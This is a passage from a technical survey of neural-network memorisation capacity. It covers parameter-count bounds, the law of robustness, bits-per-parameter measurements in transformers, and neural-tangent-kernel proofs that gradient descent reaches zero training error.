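Their network is only 12 neurons wide and about $\sqrt{n}$ layers deep. The construction requires the inputs to lie within a radius $r$ and at least $\delta$ apart, and $d$ to be at most about $\sqrt{n}$. The network's size depends on $r$, $1/\delta$ and the number of classes only through their logarithms.

The construction stores the dataset in the network's weights. The first layers project the inputs to a line, as before, and stretch the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. The construction then divides the sorted points into about $\sqrt{n}$ groups of about $\sqrt{n}$ points each. For each group it stores two very long whole numbers: $u$, formed by joining the binary digits of the rounded inputs, and $v$, formed by joining their labels. Given a new $x$, the network looks up $u$ and $v$ for $x$'s group, reads $u$ block by block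 until it finds a block that matches $x$, and outputs the corresponding block of $v$.

Suppose a group consists of the points 2, 4, 6 and 8 with the labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. With four binary digits per point, $u$ is 0010 0100 0110 1000 and $v$ is 1001. For $x = 6$, the third block of $u$ matches, so the output is the third digit of $v$, which is 0. The layers that read the digits apply a triangle-shaped function over and over. Each application brings the next binary digit to the front, and a few ReLU neurons can compute it. The construction saves parameters by using the same reading layers for all groups.

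VC dimension shows that nobody can do much better. Hold $n$ inputs fixed and let the $p$ weights of a network vary. Whether a neuron is active on a given input depends on the sign of a polynomial in the weights, and standard results limit the number of sign patterns that one layer can contribute to roughly $(np)^p$. A network with $L$ layers can therefore produce at most about $(np)^{Lp}$ labellings. To shatter the inputs it needs $2^n$, which means that

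$$n \lesssim L\,p \log_2(np).$$

The depth cannot exceed the number of weights, so $n$ is at most about $p^2$, which means $p$ is at least about $\sqrt{n}$. For networks of a fixed depth $L$, the same inequality implies that at least about $n/L$ parameters are needed, and Vardi and colleagues have a construction that matches this bound too.

This lower bound comes from shattering a single set of $n$ inputs, whichever set is easiest, while memorisation has to work for every set. Vardi and colleagues found that memorisation takes about the same number of parameters if the inputs are separated, although one would expect it to take many more. They note that without separation, by an older theorem of Eduardo Sontag, some sets of $n$ inputs cannot be shattered with fewer than about $n/2$ parameters.

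However, each weight in the construction needs about $\sqrt{n}$ bits, and Vardi and colleagues prove by a counting argument that any network with so few parameters needs similarly precise weights. If each of the $p$ weights has $B$ bits, a fixed architecture can compute at most $2^{pB}$ different functions. There are $2^n$ ways to assign binary labels to $n$ inputs, so a network that can memorise any of them must have $pB \ge n$. Letting the connections vary as well adds only about $2p\log_2 p$ bits. In general, a network with $n^{1-\epsilon}$ parameters needs weights of about $n^{\epsilon}$ bits, for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/2.

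Real computers store a weight in 16 or 32 bits. CIFAR-10's random labels contain about 166,000 bits, so a fixed architecture with 32-bit weights needs at least about 5,200 weights to memorise them, however those weights are found. This is about a tenth of the number of images. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent could find such a network. Proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss typically assume networks far wider than any in this section.

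### The price of smoothness

A function can pass through all the training points and still change so sharply that a tiny change to an input alters the label. The usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the distance by which the input moved. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a small Lipschitz constant costs a lot of parameters. Take a class of functions with $p$ parameters, and $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. With high probability, every function in the class whose training loss, in squared error, is below the noise level $\sigma^2$ by at least $\epsilon$ satisfies

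$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

Here $\tilde{\Omega}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the noise level is the average variance of the label given the input. A function that fits the training data this closely must have fitted some of the noise.

It needs several conditions. The noise must be real ($\sigma^2 > 0$), since otherwise the class might simply contain a smooth function that is right everywhere. The output must depend smoothly on the parameters, and these may grow no faster than a polynomial in $n$ and $d$. This excludes the construction with $\sqrt{n}$ parameters, whose stored numbers are exponentially large in $\sqrt{n}$. And the inputs must come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. It states that functions with a small Lipschitz constant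 are nearly constant on most inputs:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property in high dimensions.

The proof relies mainly on isoperimetry. If the labels are random signs, a single function $f$ chosen before the data are drawn must equal 1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest to fit them. At least one of these values is at least 1 away from the average of $f$, so by isoperimetry $f$ takes that value on a random input with probability at most about $\exp(-d/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2)$. The probability that $f$ fits all $n$ labels is then at most about $\exp(-nd/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2)$, ignoring constants in the exponent. With $M$ functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is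 at most $M$ times as large. Rounding each of the $p$ parameters to a fine grid makes the class finite, with $\log M$ roughly proportional to $p$. So a fit is likely only if $p$ is at least about $nd/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2$, which rearranges to the law.

If the Lipschitz constant is to stay fixed as $d$ grows, $p$ must be of order $nd$. With only $2n$ parameters, the constant must be at least of order $\sqrt{d}$. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about $nd$ parameters are enough for inputs spread over a high-dimensional sphere. Such inputs are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, so a sum of smooth bumps of radius 1, each centred on a training input and with height $y_i$, fits the data. The function stores $d$ coordinates and one label for each example, for a total of $n(d+1)$ parameters. Projecting the inputs to fewer dimensions first gives the rest of the trade-off between number of parameters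 and smoothness.

For networks of depth $D$, the lower bound on steepness falls to $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, but the bound barely depends on depth if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real images, and Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires one to ten million parameters. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, accuracy on deliberately perturbed digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about three million. That is closer to the law than to the old rule of one parameter per example, but the experiment measured accuracy on new images, while the law concerns the fit to training data. The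 law suits random labels better than digits, because random labels are pure noise, so one doesn't have to guess $\sigma$.

The law also constrains only a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an average squared gradient that is exponentially small. So a network with too few parameters to fit the data smoothly must change abruptly somewhere, but it can be almost flat on nearly all inputs.

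### The largest training set that a network fits

None of these results involves training. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured a network's effective capacity, the largest sample it fitted perfectly after training. They trained the network on a small random sample. If it got every training label right, they started again from new random weights with a larger, freshly drawn sample, and continued until the network failed. After a failure, they tried three more times with different random seeds. Requiring only 98% accuracy instead of a perfect fit made little difference.

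A network can also fail simply because someone stopped the training too early. To rule this out, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues require that every run meets three conditions:

- The gradient of the loss over all samples is close to zero. They set the threshold by hand for each type of network, from runs on small samples that the network clearly fits.
- The average loss has not fallen for ten epochs in a row.
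- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so that training had stopped at a saddle point and not at a minimum.

These checks show that a run has settled, but a different optimiser or step size might still have found a better minimum. The result is therefore the capacity of a network together with its training routine.

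The main experiments used 20 million images in ten classes, made by an image generator, because large networks can fit every image in ordinary datasets. With correct labels, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had parameters, but multilayer perceptrons didn't. With random labels, the networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters, and the number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. The older result on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, since those networks had at least 24 parameters per label. *Memorization in image classification* reports a similar result for width, which has to grow roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of randomly labelled images.

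The number of random labels a network can fit depends on more than its parameter count. Convolutional networks fitted more random labels per parameter than perceptrons or vision transformers did, even though random labels are unrelated to the local patterns that convolutions detect. Extra parameters helped more when they added depth than when they added width. Replacing the images with Gaussian noise made the labels easier to fit, possibly because noisy inputs lie further apart. On CIFAR-100, random labels became easier to fit as the number of classes increased, even though each label contained more information. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that this is because, with few classes, random labelling forces the network to put many dissimilar images into the same class.

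They also measured how many more examples each network could fit when the labels were correct than when they were random. Networks with a larger difference had a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for perceptrons. So the number of examples a network can fit depends on whether the labels follow a pattern that suits it, whereas an unrestricted function class could fit as many examples with random labels as with correct ones.

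In one experiment, a convolutional network with 8-bit weights fitted about one random label for every four weights. A ten-way label contains 3.3 bits, so this comes to roughly 0.8 bits per weight.

### Bits per parameter in transformers

Bits make it possible to compare networks that memorise different things. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used them to measure transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Morris and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. One sequence contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. A trained model that gives a sequence $x$ the probability $q(x)$ makes it possible to write $x$ down in $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits, so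 the model has stored

$$704 + \log_2 q(x)$$

bits about it. Since the sequences have nothing in common, the model can only have got this information by memorising them.

As the training set grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the maximum as the model's capacity. For models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, it averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. The constructions with $\sqrt{n}$ parameters need every digit of every weight, which these networks did not come close to using. The figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss better solutions. Morris and colleagues also cite classical work showing that single-layer perceptrons can store up to 2 bits per parameter. This is consistent with Smith and Le's logistic regression,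 which memorised slightly more random labels than it had parameters.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. When they trained all of them, the model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and reached 3.95 only after 256,000. They also studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and adapters of about the same size differed by half depending on which layers they modified. In one case, the frozen model had random weights, and its output layer was scaled so low that no token could get a probability above about 2%. The adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, which rose to 3.23 when they added a single trainable number that rescaled the outputs.

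Storing the most bits is different from memorising a dataset, which means fitting every example. One adapter trained by Tan and colleagues stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. It stored the most bits in total from the 3,200 sequences, even though it missed almost half of their information.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a dataset. They used 11 datasets of between 45 and 49,920 random facts. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, and the model had to name the object when given the other two. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

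This result leaves out the embedding table, where the model keeps one vector of trainable numbers for each entity and relation. The omission makes the result look like a large improvement on a fixed number of bits per parameter. The model that memorised the largest dataset, which had 16,640 entities, had 4,617 weights outside the table and about 316,000 inside. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each weight outside the table. A 32-bit weight can hold at most 32 bits, so most of the information must be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, capacity levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more.

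They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the size of the vocabulary. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45. The two models store about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted, so the parameters needed had mostly shifted from the embedding table to the rest of the network. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a related result. With 16 relations, a width of 128 was enough when training could adjust the embeddings, but the model needed a width of at least 512 when they were frozen at random values.

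The required width depended as much on tuning as on architecture. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, the width grew roughly as the 0.75th power of the number of facts, and the advantage of logarithmic growth disappeared.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports the lowest figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, for two-layer transformers that learned one random label for each short sequence.

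| Measurement | What the network stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random token sequences | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Random token sequences | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters on the same model | Random token sequences | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, at least 1,560 facts | Random facts, all correct | 2.04–2.19 |
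| Song and Ye | One random label per sequence | 0.785 |

The fivefold spread probably reflects differences in tasks, training length and definitions more than differences between transformers. All the figures are small compared with the 16 or 32 bits used to store a weight in memory.

Large language models are too small to fit arbitrary labels on every token of their training data, even by the most generous count of their capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up 32 gigabytes, or about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ bits, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token had one random bit as its label, the weights could store less than 2% of the labels, even if every bit of the weights were used. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could store about 0.2%. This model therefore lacks finite-sample expressivity on its own training set, although a network with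 a million parameters has it on CIFAR-10.

A network with enough capacity may also take very long to use it. Song and Ye found that the number of epochs needed to memorise random labels depended almost entirely on $\phi$, the share of the network's capacity that the labels take up:

$$\text{epochs} \approx 12.1\, e^{11.1 \phi}.$$

The formula gives about 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. It is a fit to shares of capacity between 2% and 51%, and no theory supports extending it beyond that range.

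Song and Ye then trained the same kind of network on division modulo a prime, where a rule connects inputs and labels. Some of the smaller networks had enough estimated capacity to memorise all the training examples, but they learned the rule straight away, and their accuracy on unseen examples rose together with their training accuracy. Larger networks memorised the examples first and learned the rule later. They began to do this at roughly the size where networks started to memorise an equal amount of random data faster than they learned modular division.

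## Why gradient descent can reach zero training error

The memorisation theorems construct the fitting weights directly from the data, but gradient descent has to reach them from its starting point. For example, a network with a single neuron, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, fits the single training example $x = 1$ with label 1 when $w = 1$. But if training starts from $w = -1$, the neuron outputs zero and still does after any small change to $w$, so the gradient is zero and the weight never moves.

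Extra neurons make training less likely to fail. Let $f(x) = \sum_r a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r x)$ with $m$ neurons, where each $a_r$ is a random sign that stays fixed and each $w_r$ starts at a random value. With small enough steps, training succeeds if at least one neuron starts with $a_r = 1$ and $w_r > 0$. Each neuron has a one in four chance of this, so training fails with probability $(3/4)^m$, which for 100 neurons is about 3 in 10 trillion. The other 99 neurons only help training find a solution that one neuron can already represent.

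Larger networks are harder to analyse. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, note that finding the best weights is NP-hard in some cases, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. A proof that training works must therefore rule out the hard cases. Some early proofs assumed that the inputs were Gaussian and that a hidden "teacher" network had produced the labels, so they do not cover random labels. Other researchers studied the shape of the loss surface. One 2016 result is that if a two-layer ReLU network has at least as many first-layer weights as there are examples, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable has zero training error. But the loss of a ReLU network has kinks, where it is not differentiable, and nobody could show that gradient descent does not end up at one.

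### How the outputs move during training

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, got around this by following the network's outputs on the training set instead of its weights. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_r \cdot x).$$

Each $a_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the vectors $w_r$ start as independent Gaussian draws. Training adjusts only the $w_r$. All inputs have length 1, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The analysis is easiest in the limit where the step size goes to zero and the $w_r$ move continuously in time $t$.

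Write $u_i(t)$ for the network's output on training input $x_i$ at time $t$. By the chain rule, the outputs obey

$$\frac{du}{dt} = H(t)\,(y - u), \qquad H_{ij}(t) = (x_i \cdot x_j) \times \big(\text{share of neurons active on both } x_i \text{ and } x_j\big).$$

Neuron $r$ is active on an input $x$ if $w_r \cdot x$ is at least zero. The entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much correcting the error on example $j$ also changes the output on example $i$. It is large when the two inputs point in similar directions and activate many of the same neurons.

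$H(t)$ is the neural tangent kernel of this network, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of its outputs with respect to its weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training when the layers are infinitely wide. If $H$ were constant, the component of the error $y - u$ along each eigenvector of $H$ would shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue were also positive, the whole error would shrink to zero for any labels, including random ones.

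For a network of finite width, Du and colleagues had to show that $H(t)$ starts with positive eigenvalues and keeps them.

The starting matrix is an average over $m$ random neurons. As $m$ grows, it approaches a fixed matrix $H^\infty$ that depends only on the inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$, $\lambda_0$, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Suppose that $\lambda_0$ were zero. Then there would be coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_n$, not all zero, such that the sum of $c_i x_i$ over the inputs that activate a neuron with weights $w$ is zero for almost every $w$. Let $w$ cross the plane $w \cdot x_k = 0$ at a point that lies on none of the other inputs' planes. Such a point exists because $x_k$ is not parallel to any other input. Only the $k$-th term switches on or off, so the sum jumps by $c_k x_k$. Since the sum is zero on both sides, $c_k$ must be zero. The same argument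 works for every $k$, which contradicts the assumption that the coefficients are not all zero.

$H(t)$ changes only when neurons switch between active and inactive on some training input. Neuron $r$ can switch for input $x_i$ only if its weights move by at least $|w_r(0) \cdot x_i|$, and few neurons start very close to the switching point. So $H(t)$ stays close to $H(0)$ as long as no $w_r$ moves further than about $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability the theorem allows.

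And the weights do stay close to where they started. While the smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ is at least $\lambda_0/2$, the error falls exponentially, so the total distance that any neuron travels is at most

$$\lVert w_r(t) - w_r(0) \rVert \le \frac{\sqrt{n}\; \lVert y - u(0) \rVert}{\sqrt{m}\,\lambda_0}.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ appears because all $m$ neurons contribute to fitting the labels. With four times as many neurons, each needs to move only half as far.

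The last two steps rely on each other. The weights stay close if the eigenvalues stay positive, and the eigenvalues stay positive if the weights stay close. If the distance that the weights can travel is smaller than the distance that $H$ tolerates, neither condition can fail first, so both hold forever. The starting error $\lVert y - u(0)\rVert$ is about $\sqrt{n/\delta}$, so comparing the two distances gives

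$$m \gtrsim \frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\, \delta^3}.$$

At this width, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random starting weights,

$$\lVert u(t) - y \rVert^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\, \lVert u(0) - y \rVert^2$$

for any labels of bounded size. Du and colleagues prove the same for ordinary gradient descent with a small enough step size, and for continuous training of both layers at once. They also trained such networks on 1,000 random inputs with random Gaussian labels. As they made the networks wider, the loss fell faster, fewer neurons switched and the weights moved less, as the proof predicts.

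### Two inputs 60 degrees apart

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use a formula for the entries of $H^\infty$ that makes small cases easy to work out. If $\theta$ is the angle between two inputs of length 1, the entry is

$$\frac{\cos\theta\,(\pi - \theta)}{2\pi}.$$

An input makes an angle of zero with itself, which gives 1/2. For two inputs 60 degrees apart the formula gives 1/6, so

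$$H^\infty = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/6 \\ 1/6 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$ with eigenvalue 2/3 and $(1, -1)$ with eigenvalue 1/3. Suppose the network is very wide and its outputs start near zero. If both inputs have the label 1, the error shrinks as $e^{-2t/3}$ and reaches 1% of its starting value at about $t = 6.9$. If the labels are 1 and $-1$, the error shrinks as $e^{-t/3}$ and reaches 1% at about $t = 13.8$. The network fits both sets of labels, but it takes twice as long when the two similar inputs have opposite labels.

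Arora and colleagues showed that this holds in general. Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of $H^\infty$ and $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, the remaining error is close to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i \cdot y)^2}.$$

Gradient descent quickly fits labels that align with the eigenvectors of large eigenvalues. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, the eigenvalues fall off fast. The true labels lie mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels are spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains why random labels took Zhang and colleagues longer to fit. Arora and colleagues also constructed the worst possible labels, which lie entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and these took even longer to fit. Du's bound could not show these differences in speed because it uses $\lambda_0$ as the rate for all labels.

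The same matrix gives a measure of how complicated the labels are, $y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1} y$. In the example it is 3 for equal labels and 6 for opposite ones. The measure is roughly the square of the total distance that all the weights together travel during training. For a wide enough network trained for long enough from small starting weights, the population loss is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\, y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1} y}{n}}$$

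plus a term that shrinks with $n$, for losses that stay between 0 and 1 and do not change too steeply. The number of neurons does not appear. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, but only for the networks within reach of the starting weights instead of the full class. If the weights can travel a total distance of $B$, the complexity is at most about $B/\sqrt{2n}$.

For random labels of $\pm 1$, the average of the measure is $\sum_i 1/\lambda_i$. The eigenvalues of $H^\infty$ add up to $n/2$, so this sum is at least $2n$. The bound on the population loss is then about 2 or more, which correctly guarantees nothing. If the labels come from a linear function $\beta \cdot x$, the measure is at most $9\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ however many examples there are. With $\lVert\beta\rVert = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the main term of the bound is about 0.04. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share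 of the true labels in MNIST and CIFAR with random ones, the measure and the error on new images rose almost together. The measure therefore passes the test that Zhang and colleagues later proposed, at least for these networks, and one can compute it before training.

$H^\infty$ also determines what such a network outputs on inputs it has never seen. If the outputs start at zero, the trained network computes

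$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (H^\infty)^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ is the cosine formula above. Consider an input halfway between the two training inputs, at 30 degrees from each. When both labels are 1, the output there is 1.08. When the labels are 1 and $-1$, it is 0. The training data could have had any labels, but once they are given, nothing about the function between them is free.

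### The widths in the theorems

The theorem of Du and colleagues requires an enormous number of neurons. For 50,000 images, $n^6$ alone is about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$, and dividing by $\lambda_0^4$ multiplies this by at least 16, because $\lambda_0$ cannot exceed 1/2. Even for the two inputs above, with $\lambda_0 = 1/3$, the formula requires about 41 million neurons for 95% confidence if its unstated constant is 1. In the random-label experiments, 512 hidden neurons were almost enough to reach zero training error on CIFAR-10.

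Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) extended the result to deep networks in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. They assume only that no two inputs are closer than some minimum distance, and prove that both full and stochastic gradient descent reach zero training error on ReLU networks of any depth, as well as on convolutional networks and residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. The width must be polynomial in the number of examples and layers, and they admit that the polynomial is very large, mainly because of the worst cases at the ReLU's kink.

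*Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) reduced the required width for two-layer networks, and *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced it for deep ones. Zou and Gu also compared the results. Since $\lambda_0$ is hard to interpret, they restated the two-layer conditions in terms of $\phi$, the smallest distance between two inputs. They proved that $\lambda_0$ is at least of order $\phi/n^2$, and substituting this bound raises the powers of $n$ considerably. The table gives the required number of neurons per hidden layer, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, for networks with one output trained by full gradient descent. $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and $\lVert X \rVert$ is the spectral norm of the matrix of inputs.

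| Result | Network | Width in terms of $\lambda_0$ | Width in terms of $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2018) | Two-layer ReLU | $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ | $n^{14}/\phi^4$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two-layer ReLU | $n\lVert X \rVert^6/\lambda_0^4$ | $n^9 \lVert X \rVert^6/\phi^4$ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep ReLU | – | $n^{24} L^{12}/\phi^8$ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep ReLU | – | $n^8 L^{12}/\phi^4$ |

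For 50,000 images, $n^{24}$ is about $6 \times 10^{112}$ and $n^8$ is about $4 \times 10^{37}$, both far too large to guide the design of a real network. They are sufficient conditions derived from a chain of cautious inequalities, and nobody suggests that training fails below them.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation function greatly lowers the requirement. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) requires a width of order $n^4$, apart from factors that depend on the inputs. The required width grows exponentially with depth in ordinary networks but only with the square of the depth in residual ones. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi counted parameters instead of neurons. They showed that about $n^2$ parameters are enough for a two-layer network with a smooth activation and inputs spread at random over a sphere. For 50,000 examples, that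 is 2.5 billion parameters, roughly two thousand times as many as in Zhang and colleagues' smallest network. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, a constant multiple of $n$ was enough. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lowers the requirement below $n^2$ for shallow networks with both layers trained at once, and still obtains exponential convergence.

Two results lower the required number of parameters to roughly $n$, the minimum for fitting arbitrary real labels, but both depend on important conditions.

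Kawaguchi and Huang prove their result for networks of any depth with smooth activations. The last hidden layer must have at least about $n$ neurons, but the layer before it can be so narrow that the total number of parameters is still proportional to $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. However, their proof sets the step size to zero for every layer except the output layer, so the hidden layers keep their random starting weights and training only fits a linear model to their outputs. With $n$ or more random neurons in the last hidden layer, that layer's outputs for the $n$ training inputs are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear model can fit any labels. The network reaches the lowest possible loss, but the proof does not describe how people train deep networks.

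Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, avoid the very wide layer. They show that the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is large when the number of weights between the last two hidden layers is proportional to $n$, up to logarithms, so about $\sqrt{n}$ neurons are enough. They use this to prove that the network can memorise the data and that gradient descent converges. The activation function must be smooth, no layer may be much wider than the one before it, and the inputs must be independent draws from a distribution with a concentration property similar to the one in Bubeck and Sellke's law. The result on gradient descent also requires specially chosen starting weights. The theorem requires the number of weights to grow faster than $n \log^8 n$, and for $n = 50{,}000$ the factor $\log^8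 n$ is about 190 million. The result therefore establishes how the requirement grows with $n$, but gives no usable width for a data set of this size.

### Lazy training

The more serious objection to these theorems concerns how they work. Most of them prove convergence by showing that the weights hardly move. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's result for smooth activations, for example, the weights travel a distance of about $\sqrt{n}$, while the starting weights have a length of at least about $n$. For 50,000 examples, that is a change of roughly half a per cent. When the weights $w$ stay this close to their starting values $w_0$, the network is almost equal to its linear approximation,

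$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the entries of the gradient $\nabla_w f(x; w_0)$. The random starting weights fix these features before the network has seen any data. Theorists call this lazy training. Kawaguchi and Huang's network is a more extreme case, because the weights in its hidden layers do not change at all. A lazily trained network is a kernel method, and earlier experiments had shown that kernel methods can fit random labels. Allen-Zhu and colleagues include the equivalence with the neural tangent kernel among their results.

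*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) describes what this kind of theory cannot explain. It covers models of the form $\sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i f_i(x)$, where the features $f_i$ are random functions chosen without knowledge of the target and training adjusts only the coefficients $u_i$.

Yehudai and Shamir's simplest case is a linear target, $w^* \cdot x$, where $w^*$ has length 1 and $x$ is Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. The features are $w_i \cdot x$ for $r$ random directions $w_i$, so the model can only produce directions that are combinations of the $w_i$. If $r = d/2$, these span a random subspace with half the dimensions, so on average the model cannot capture half of the squared length of $w^*$. They prove that for $r \le d/2$ the mean squared error is almost certainly at least 1/4, whatever the coefficients. Gradient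 descent on the weights of one linear neuron easily finds $w^*$.

For a linear target, $d$ features would solve the problem. For a single ReLU neuron, the cost can be exponential. The target is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^* \cdot x + b^*)$, where $w^*$ has length $d^3$ and the constant $b^*$ is at most about $6d^4$ in size. If a random-feature model has a mean squared error of at most 1/50 on this target, then with high probability

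$$r \cdot \max_i |u_i| \ge \frac{e^{cd}}{200\, d^4}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. So either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must grow exponentially with the dimension. One version of the theorem holds for every direction of $w^*$ and covers features that begin with a random linear map, such as untrained networks of any depth. Another allows almost any features, including standard kernels and the gradient features of lazy ReLU networks, but guarantees only that some hard neuron exists.

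The proof uses a sum of about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons that share the same direction $w$ but have different constants. This sum is a wave that zigzags many times as $x$ moves along $w$. When $w$ is random, the wave's average squared correlation with any function fixed in advance is exponentially small in $d$, because the ups and downs cancel. A combination of fixed features with moderate coefficients therefore cannot approximate the wave. If the features could approximate every neuron in the sum, adding up the approximations would give the wave, so they must fail on at least one neuron. Parity functions, whose value flips whenever any one of a set of bits flips, are hard for fixed features to approximate for a similar reason.

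The theorem requires high accuracy, with an error below 1/50 on a target that takes values of order $d^3$ or more. Yehudai and Shamir show that $w^*$ can be shorter if the error is also smaller. If $w^*$ has length 1, the theorem applies only to errors below about $1/(50d^3)$, so it does not rule out a rough approximation of an ordinary neuron by random features. It still establishes a gap between random features and gradient descent, which is known to learn single ReLU neurons from Gaussian inputs. Those results usually leave out the constant $b^*$, but Yehudai and Shamir do not expect this to make a real difference.

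The theorem is compatible with the convergence results because it concerns the error over the whole distribution, and a model with enough random features can still fit any labels on a finite training set. But it undermines the inference from these proofs to real networks. If a real network generalises better than a lazy one would, its weights must have moved in a way that the proofs rule out.

In the lazy regime, theorists can prove that gradient descent fits any labels, but the trained function is far from arbitrary. It is a particular combination of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, and one can write it down in advance, as in the example with two inputs.

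### Networks whose weights move

Whether a wide network is lazy depends partly on how its output is scaled. Du and colleagues divide the sum over neurons by $\sqrt{m}$. If every neuron moves a distance $\Delta$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about $m\Delta/\sqrt{m} = \sqrt{m}\,\Delta$. To change the output by 1, each neuron therefore needs to move only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider. If the sum is divided by $m$ instead, the output changes by only about $\Delta$, so the distance each neuron has to move does not shrink with width.

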